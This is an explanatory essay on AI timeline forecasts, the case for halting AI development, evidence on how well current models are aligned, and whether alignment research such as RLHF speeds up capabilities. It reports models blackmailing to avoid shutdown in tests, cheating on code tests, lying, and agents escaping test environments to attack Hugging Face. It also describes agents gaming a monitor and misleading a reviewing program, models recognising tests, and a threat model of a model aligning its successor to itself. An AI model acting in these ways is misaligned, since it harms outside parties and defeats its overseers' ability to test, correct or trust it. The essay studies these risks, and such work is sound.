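The group has revised its dates in both directions since then. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), in February 2026 it estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's speed and moved its estimate for artificial general intelligence to between 2029 and 2032. Two months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would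 rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August the group estimated real progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed.

One of its methods uses u, the factor by which AI speeds up programming at the leading companies, and assumes that u − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current u of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a u of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, the gain grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

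The answer depends heavily on the starting value. METR once measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought those numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If u was 1.2 in August, the same calculation gives a period of about 33 months, ending in spring 2029. A more elaborate version of the model lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

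After METR's report on Anthropic, the group's forecasters shortened their timelines again. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could take over AI research, in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and worries that some people are overreacting.

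In the August update, which came before that report, one of the AI Futures Project's three forecasters gave the Automated Coder, a system that takes over only the programming, a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The model's own figures were 70 and nearly 90 percent, which seemed too confident to the forecaster. The lower estimates left a 20 percent chance that the system would take more than eight years to arrive.

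| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI staff | Autumn 2023 | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2032, mean 2038 |
| Krueger, on For Humanity | Early 2026 | Time to change course runs out | By early 2031 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median about 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
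| Kokotajlo's medians in the simple method, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Spring 2028 |
| Another forecaster, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland, in Mowshowitz | Before METR's November report | Superhuman AI Researcher | Median about 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, in Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
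| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Possible takeover by AIs | Within 6 to 12 months |

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. AI could take over programming before the rest of AI research, and AI research before the rest of white-collar work. People who fear recursive self-improvement care mainly about when AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so events by the end of 2027 will fairly test its latest forecast only if nobody does.

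### Whether little time favours a halt

Campaigns for a halt also take time. The argument from short timelines works only if alignment research needs more time than remains and a campaign can win a halt before that time runs out. The halt then has to last at least as long as the extra time the research needs.

Suppose alignment research needs twenty years and a campaign for a halt needs four. MIRI's median estimate in 2023 left nine years, which is enough for the campaign but not for the research. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 leaves about a year, which is too short for either. Governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty, and the colleague who dissented from MIRI's new strategy doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case against relying on research, but beyond some point they also weaken the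 case for campaigning.

The AI Futures Project answers by calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A handful of companies could stop sooner than governments could agree on a treaty, so P might be months for the first pause and years for the treaty. Campaigners also don't know T. Someone who gives 2027 a one-in-three chance can still campaign for the sake of the other two-thirds, and Mowshowitz warns against plans that fail if the crucial events come after 2027.

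The time needed to solve alignment is just as uncertain. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought that alignment might be solved within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and guessed that only ten to twenty people had tried original lines of attack. The commenter noted that late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein made the search unnecessary. This is a good reason not to infer from slow progress so far that alignment will take a long time, but it doesn't make a breakthrough likely before any particular date. A person with only one year left to solve alignment would be relying on luck.

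AI might also shorten the time needed to solve alignment. If it doubles the pace of research, alignment researchers get more done in each remaining year, which a comparison in calendar years doesn't account for. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both alignment and deep learning. The evidence so far suggests that AI helps more with capabilities, because companies can check benchmark scores automatically, while much safety research depends on judgment. When models designed tests for dangerous AI, which is a form of safety work, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. However, the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, on tasks with checkable answers.

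Other researchers see a short timeline as a reason to continue technical work. If dangerous AI arrives in two years, it will probably resemble today's models, so work on their faults will apply to it directly. Over thirty years, new designs might make that work obsolete. This argument holds only if partial safeguards help, for example if better monitoring lowers the risk even when nobody has solved alignment. Someone who thinks only a full solution prevents catastrophe will see little value in such work, and will favor a halt if they also think one is politically achievable in time.

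Researchers who agree on capability trends and an arrival date can still disagree about whether to leave technical work to campaign for a halt, because that is a strategic judgment that depends partly on how soon a particular person could be useful. A trained researcher can improve the monitoring of next month's model, whereas a new campaigner has to learn the job and build contacts. A researcher whose forecast drops from nine years to one might reasonably decide that it is too late to change careers. Another with the same forecast might join the campaign at once because they think a few months of public alarm is the only thing that could still work.

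## The judgment that alignment is far from solved

People who say that alignment is unsolved may mean any of three things. The first is that current models still sometimes lie, cheat or break rules, and their makers can't prevent it. The second is that present methods will stop working on systems smarter than people. The third is that research is too slow to find better methods before somebody builds such a system.

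The argument for a halt because alignment is unsolved depends on two claims: that present methods won't work on smarter systems, and that research is too slow to produce better methods in time. Otherwise, companies could keep using present methods or switch to better ones when they needed them. Unreliability alone is a weaker reason for a halt, since companies could keep unreliable models away from dangerous jobs.

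Few specialists claim that today's models are reliable. Financial Express (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Specialists disagree mostly about how fast the models are improving and whether the improvement will last.

### How today's models behave

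Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is one of the best-known optimists. In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He had been much more nervous in early 2025, when companies were using more reinforcement learning and the resulting models misbehaved in worrying ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on the tests for its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid a shutdown.

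Anthropic tracks its progress on alignment with automated audits. One AI model tries to get another to misbehave in an invented situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the target could prevent by hurting someone, and a separate model judges what happened. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike reports that some extra training data and prompts reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

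Leike calls auditing very imperfect, partly because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Anthropic found that some training data was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed it. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing the good scores, reducing it should have made them worse, so this is fair evidence that most of the improvement was real. But the evidence covers only awareness that Anthropic could detect, and Leike said he couldn't speak for other companies' models. His colleague Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, saw signs that models were getting better at telling when they were in a test.

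The most serious failures came half a year after Leike's post. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team at Anthropic, stressed that nobody had asked the models to do this.

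METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. If so, they were trying to get a good score in ways their developers never intended. Researchers have known about this kind of failure for years, but here it harmed an outside company. The attack is strong evidence that current models are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they have lasting goals of their own. It doesn't contradict Leike's near-zero figure for blackmail, but it means a near-zero score on one kind of misbehaviour gives little assurance about other kinds.

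Researchers catch much of this misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before acting. Hubinger doubts that this will be enough for long. A model might be able to sabotage a safety experiment just by changing a plus to a minus in the code, which takes little written reasoning. One commenter under his post expected written reasoning to eventually become unreadable or disappear, but thought reading it would be quite useful if dangerous AI came soon. For now, Claude's attempts to cheat tend to appear in its reasoning.

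Companies also rate the risk from their models, in the system cards that accompany new models or in separate reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In September 2026, Hubinger pointed to Anthropic's latest risk report and called the risk from present models low. Such ratings depend on what a model can do as well as how it behaves, so a badly aligned model can still get a low rating if it is too weak to do much damage.

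The same distinction explains how alignment can improve while the danger grows. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but each failure does three times as much damage, the expected damage still rises by half.

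### Why present methods might stop working

The best-known argument that present methods won't transfer is Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants", but most of them fit into one argument. He and Soares made the case again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The online resources for its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", cover questions such as why it isn't easy to make AIs nice.

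Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some huge, world-protecting task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think alignment is impossible. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with how training works. A training program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the numbers inside the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the network, and many different goals could lead to the same good outputs during training, including a wish to help people, a wish for their approval, and a plan to behave until nobody can interfere. His main example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting other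 things and, once they were clever enough, invented contraception.

Training also corrects beliefs better than it corrects goals. It penalizes the wrong predictions a model makes when it has false beliefs about the world, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as the model behaves well on every case in the training set. Yudkowsky concludes that in situations very unlike its training, a model's abilities will carry over further than its good behaviour. Looking inside the network may not help, because training a model against a detector of bad thoughts also rewards bad thoughts that the detector misses.

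Developers can only safely experiment on systems too weak to kill everyone, but some alignment problems may appear only in stronger ones. For instance, a system can't seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it has a real chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky guesses, without data, that about half of alignment problems would appear after deliberate deception does. The argument doesn't depend on that estimate, only on some important problems appearing late.

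Finally, engineers usually learn from a failure and try again, but they couldn't do so after an alignment failure that killed everybody. Yudkowsky adds that the leading developer would have little time to get alignment right, because others would soon catch up. In 2022 he assumed that five more developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

A halt would deal with only part of this. Yudkowsky wrote in the same essay that an agreement among powerful actors to hold back would only delay the deadline, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. He considers the need to succeed on the first dangerous attempt a threat to humanity by itself, even with unlimited time. This helps explain why he and Soares would use a halt to make people smarter before anyone tries again.

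### Replies to the argument

Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough, so his reason for leaving technical alignment work is nearly the opposite of the campaigners'.

Garriga-Alonso argues that the older theories of AI danger made predictions that have failed. AI hasn't passed the human range of intelligence in minutes, and it doesn't always behave like a ruthless optimizer. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they already have a detailed concept of goodness before anyone trains them to behave well. This answers an old worry that AI might never grasp human values, but not Yudkowsky's worry, because a system can understand what people want and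 still have different goals.

Christiano has criticized the comparison between AI training and evolution. He thinks animal breeding is a closer analogy, because developers can watch the results and change what they select for. If people carefully bred humans for friendliness, he expects the result to be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and thinks the method might fail only far beyond it. This is a good reason to doubt that training must go wrong early, but it applies less to superintelligence, which would be far beyond the human range.

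Garriga-Alonso also rejects the idea that there will be only one try. New models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly from one version to the next, so he thinks that no single model will suddenly be able to take over and that people can fail many times and learn from each failure. Hubinger agrees that a sudden takeover by one new model is unlikely, but he worries about what happens when models help to design their successors. A misaligned model could align the next one to itself instead of to people and leave the takeover to a later, more capable system, in which case the decisive failure would happen early and nobody would notice it.

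People who debate the book often disagree about how different the decisive attempt would be from earlier ones. In the discussion around *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant argued that moving to a new setting doesn't always break things, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The other side replies that this new setting matters because the AI could, for the first time, confidently expect to win.

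Many optimists hope to use each generation of AI to supervise the next. Garriga-Alonso points to an experiment in which non-experts, with help from AI, managed to supervise a stronger, misaligned model. A critic replied that the non-experts had skills the AI lacked, and that this advantage will disappear once AI is better at everything. Garriga-Alonso answered that people need only the help of an aligned AI nearly as strong as the one they supervise.

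That answer depends on how far apart successive generations are. Hubinger argues that AI improves exponentially, so the gaps will widen and supervision will get harder. A commenter who had worked on Epoch's Capabilities Index objected that whether the gaps widen depends on the units. Suppose three successive models can do tasks that take a person 10, 20 and 40 hours. The gap grows from 10 hours to 20, but each model can still do tasks twice as long as the last one could. The commenter thought the ratio was closer to the right measure, and that gaps between recent models hadn't been growing. An experiment could check whether a model supervises its successor as well at high levels of ability as at low ones.

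### Whether research can keep up

In July 2023, OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes how a new team, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research as well as a person, and then have it solve the rest of the problem. The deadline is mid-2027. Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and in January 2026 he still described the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved.

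Hubinger was blunter in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He publicly agreed with Coxon that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that above 10 percent within the next decade. According to Nolan, Hubinger also said the company had no plan so far for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to find one. In a follow-up that Financial Express reproduces, he said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

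Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has such a plan, and his admission doesn't make his employer look good. In 2025 he called handing the hard parts to an automated researcher "a very good plan", so he presumably now means that nobody knows how to do the hard parts themselves. His statement is good evidence that researchers haven't solved the problem, but much weaker evidence that they can't solve it in time.

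Leike thinks people can align superintelligence indirectly, by building an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. The AI would be about as clever as they are, so they could still check its work. He argues that if people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, so could many AIs of the same ability.

Anthropic tested part of this plan in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents that worked on one fault at a time. The ten faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, obeying disguised harmful requests, and exploiting flaws in a measure of success. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program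 scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the models' original scores and perfect ones. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

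Chen and colleagues also paid 28 alignment researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 percent on average, though the best human idea came much closer. The comparison favours the agents, though, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas each of the agents' figures is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

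One of the experiments bears on whether a weaker AI can align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. So the result supports Leike's plan only for a small step in capability, where people could still judge the outcome.

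The study covers only faults that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that a new or rare fault may have no benchmark for the agents to improve on. Other faults may appear only when a model works for days, and testing for those would be slow, so alignment could fall behind capabilities. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The title of a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is stronger than the paper's title.

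A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the detected cheating produced a method that the paper reports. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, but says this may not hold for future models.

Harder research may depend on judgments that no benchmark can score. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on training models for tasks that require such judgments, despite considerable effort. But he argues that much of alignment research has measurable results. For example, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Leike adds that automating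 the engineering would make people much more productive even if they still had to supply the judgment.

A reader of Leike's post raised another difficulty. Human scientists correct each other partly because different groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistake, with no independent group to catch it. Running more copies would then speed up the research without making its conclusions more trustworthy.

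### Why people read the same results differently

Leike and Hubinger agree on most of the facts. Both think current models are fairly well aligned, and both say the hard part hasn't begun, because people can still understand and check what the models do. Leike thinks researchers can build on their successes one step at a time. Hubinger gives more weight to the fact that all of those successes came while checking was easy. He is most worried about training models to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, such as running a profitable business, because that training rewards gathering money and influence. Companies had done little of this training when he wrote.

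Yudkowsky disagrees with Hubinger about what good behaviour shows. Hubinger had written that it would be a close call if he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each reach after long reflection. Yudkowsky replied that the model had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to a median human. Both had access to the same conversations with the model, but Hubinger was judging the preferences it displays, while Yudkowsky was judging the unknown preferences he thinks produce that display.

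Chen and colleagues found that agents' improvement didn't carry over to other tests when they optimized for just one benchmark, but did when they optimized for several at once. A pessimist can take this as evidence that training teaches a model to satisfy the measure, as Yudkowsky warned, though an optimist can reply that the remedy was simply to use more measures.

The numbers people give are often closer together than their tone suggests.

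| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 5–8%, down from 40–50% | Human extinction from AI, assuming no further progress on alignment |
| Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research | 7% | Existential risk from misalignment, if governments coordinate and safety work gets heavy investment |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
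| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Yudkowsky | Close to 100% | AI killing everyone, with the methods of 2022 |

Dalrymple and Greenblatt give similar figures, but Dalrymple assumes no further progress on alignment, while Greenblatt assumes a great effort. Greenblatt told Transformer that methods for supervising stronger AI had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

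An optimist could change their mind if a model passed every audit and then turned out to have been hiding its goals, or if improvements like those in the August study disappeared after long training on real-world tasks. Researchers could test the second possibility now, and if the improvements lasted, that should reassure someone like Hubinger. They could also plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether auditors find it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study in which audits caught a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model trained to do so secretly would be a harder and more useful test.

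It is less clear what would change Yudkowsky's mind. His essay does describe a kind of success that would matter, in which researchers predict the problems of stronger systems, produce those problems early in weaker ones, and find fixes that still work later. If they did this for several generations of models, his claim that abilities carry over further than good behaviour would look much weaker, though he could still say that the decisive step lay ahead. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique of the book called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The complaint in that title is fair for the final prediction, since nobody could test it and survive if it is right, but not for the steps that lead to it.

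### How far evidence can settle the three claims

The claim that current models are unreliable is the easiest to check. A single serious failure shows that a model isn't perfectly reliable, and there were several in the July incidents. It is much harder to show that a model is reliable enough. In December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the levels of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. If a model passes n independent tests in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. To show a failure rate below one in a million with that confidence, they would need about three million realistic tests without a failure, and the model must not behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested.

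Researchers can only partly test whether alignment methods that work on current models will keep working on more capable ones. They can try the methods that worked on one generation of models on the next, and repeated failures or successes should change people's confidence. But the question concerns systems that don't exist yet, and experiments become more dangerous as the models tested get closer to those systems.

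The claim that research is too slow is the hardest to check because it combines a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive with guesses about how much work is left and how much of it AI can do. OpenAI's 2023 plan aimed for a solution by mid-2027, but missing that date would show only that one plan was too optimistic.

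## The fear that alignment research speeds up AI capabilities

Alignment research may bring dangerous AI closer before anyone knows how to control it, because a method for making an AI system do what its makers want usually also makes the system more useful. Researchers call this unintended contribution to AI's abilities a capabilities externality.

Neither MIRI, Krueger, nor Leahy gave the fear of speeding up AI capabilities as a reason for leaving research, but MIRI and Leahy's company, Conjecture, were both worried enough about it to keep findings private. How much the fear matters depends on how much the research speeds up capabilities compared with how much good it does.

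### How safety work could speed up AI

Alignment research speeds up AI capabilities most directly by making models easier to sell. Companies struggle to sell a model that ignores instructions or insults customers, so a technique that fixes this brings in money, which pays for larger models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may also hold back AI development inside the companies, because developers can't make much use of uncontrollable systems for automated research. If so, solving those problems would also speed up development.

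Safety research can also lead to better training. Interpretability researchers study how a trained network produces its answers, and if they find out why it reasons badly, engineers may be able to build one that reasons well. Something like this has happened in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren, Basart and colleagues observed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning and for making them better at mathematics.

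Companies can benefit from safety research by reading the papers, even if they don't employ the researchers. When a paper warns of a dangerous ability, other developers may also learn that the ability is within reach.

Finally, people who learn to train and study large models for safety research acquire skills that AI companies want. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who warns that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities. He gives no figures in the quoted passage, though someone could collect them by tracking people's careers.

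### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The longest argument about these effects concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. Such a model may continue a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers usually first train it on good answers that people have written. Then the model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.

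Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A is one point ahead and 88 percent if A is two points ahead. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers with higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes it harder for the language model to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

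People can train a model by recognizing good answers, without having to define them. This appealed to alignment researchers, who had struggled to write down human values. It suits product teams for the same reason, and the same procedure can teach a model to be honest, be polite or write better advertisements.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of alignment work. He first wrote about the approach in 2015, and before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought human judgments were too expensive to train with. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with real people instead. In 2019, a team led by Geoffrey Irving completed a first version for language models, which required building a good deal of infrastructure.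 Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. He left in early 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

He never thought RLHF would be enough. People can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and a system might behave well until it is too late to stop it. He wanted a working version of the simple method so that researchers could see how it failed and test improvements, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

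### The dispute over ChatGPT

In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic he calls Oliver argued that RLHF had done serious damage. Oliver estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF, since he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that the rest of the industry was about to invent RLHF, because the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI staff.

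Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was much easier for ordinary people to use, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations. As evidence, he noted that text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model that had gone through full RLHF, was only modestly better on similar tasks than text-davinci-002, which hadn't.

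OpenAI had trained the older model in that comparison to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, which is a way of learning from human feedback. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also have started from different data. So the comparison gives some evidence of the value of the reinforcement learning step, but little evidence of what OpenAI could have done without human ratings.

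The critic found a new example in early 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot called Sydney that behaved badly towards its users. Relying on another commenter's guess, he believed Microsoft had trained it on sample conversations without RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". Another participant answered that Sydney kept repeating itself, which older models trained without RLHF didn't do, so Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly. A third guessed that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but prevents many of its bad ones, and that companies look largely at the bad ones when deciding whether to release a model. That could reconcile the two sides, because RLHF could then improve benchmark scores only modestly and still matter a great deal to sales.

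The disagreement narrowed once both sides gave numbers. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. An extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of that, a share Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the extra money went more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI spending does. He also believed RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's effect, so his figures imply that RLHF sped up the arrival of powerful AI by four to eight weeks.

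Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. His estimate can't be compared directly with the estimates in weeks, because those cover a whole product rather than one person's work. Both kinds of estimate depend on guesses about how quickly investment turns into progress.

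People with very short timelines have more reason to regret losing sixteen weeks. That is nearly a third of the single year that some forecasters now allow, but a small part of the nine years in MIRI's 2023 median forecast.

Whether RLHF was a mistake also depends on what alignment research gained from it. Bringing dangerous AI eight weeks closer would be worthwhile if RLHF also put alignment research a year ahead, but not if it taught researchers nothing about controlling systems smarter than people. Christiano accepts that if this whole approach to alignment can't work, that would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF". He thinks it can work, at least for modestly superhuman systems. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that present methods will fail on smarter systems should therefore find the same speedup much less excusable.

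Christiano also conceded that he was wrong to expect the follow-up methods to start working on fairly small models. They needed models about 100 times larger than he had predicted, so alignment researchers would have lost less than he thought at the time by leaving the basic method for others to develop.

He also doubts that keeping AI unhelpful is a good way to slow it down, and compares this to opposing a better tax code so that people will hate taxes more. He argues that if companies don't see what their models can do, they will invest less now and then rush to catch up later, when there is less time to adapt. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* asked whether it wouldn't be better if people then decided together not to rush, which is roughly what campaigners for a halt want. Christiano's argument holds only if nobody can prevent the later rush.

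An early shock may also have had benefits. Christiano called it plausible that a slightly earlier public awakening was good on balance. The public response that made MIRI more hopeful about a halt came in the year after ChatGPT's release.

### Keeping research private

MIRI acted on this fear in 2018, when it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication had a specific safety benefit. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, a critique of such policies, attributes MIRI's decision to concern about short timelines and about advancing capabilities.

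The caution extended to private conversations. The critique quotes a later account by someone who thought MIRI had been "overly cautious". The worry was that Soares and Yudkowsky think about AI in a way that helps with both alignment and capabilities, and that if they discussed their work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread to OpenAI and speed it up. The writer concluded that MIRI didn't have enough evidence for this and should have shared more.

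Secrecy makes the policy hard to judge. MIRI said in 2020 that its research from this period had largely failed, so the ideas it kept secret may not have helped anyone. But some of them might have been useful to OpenAI even though they didn't solve alignment. One commenter on the critique said they couldn't tell who was right without knowing the secrets.

Most of the debate about publication now concerns interpretability, because understanding a network could help people both supervise and improve it. Soares supports the research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He has encouraged researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance the best models' capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, suggested that researchers choose safer topics where they can, and otherwise think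 carefully about whom they tell.

The critique argues that this caution does more harm than good. Researchers who can't talk freely make slower progress, and the engineers who build the most powerful models never see work that might make those models safer. It also argues that researchers can't just avoid the risky topics, because nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning something about how to build a general intelligence. If that is right, a strict rule against advancing capabilities would exclude most of the promising work.

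The commenter who couldn't judge MIRI's secrets preferred to decide case by case whether to share an idea, and described one kind worth holding back. If an idea is correct and anyone who builds artificial general intelligence will have to discover it, somebody else will eventually publish it. The researcher can then discuss it openly, having lost little by waiting. But this works only if alignment research doesn't need the idea sooner. The commenter found such decisions stressful and never expected to learn whether they had been right.

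### Ellen's case against safety jobs at AI companies

Remmelt Ellen, who wants lawsuits and regulators to restrict AI companies, goes further. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, he argues that safety researchers do more harm than good by working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and gives four reasons:

- **The problem outgrows the research.** Other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, so safety researchers can't catch up with all the ways that things could go wrong.
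- **Safety work helps capabilities.** Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and research into dangerous abilities can inspire other people to build them.
- **Competition changes the job.** Managers can order safety staff to do commercial work, and people who work long hours among well-paid colleagues may lose their independence of judgment.
- **Safety work improves the company's image,** which helps it to recruit, lobby and sell.

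Only the second reason is about safety research's side effects on capabilities, but the first makes it much more serious. If safety research can't succeed, even a slight contribution to capabilities makes it harmful on balance. Ellen says in one sentence that it can't succeed, but doesn't argue for this in the post. Someone who expects safety methods to work could accept everything he says about products and still take the job.

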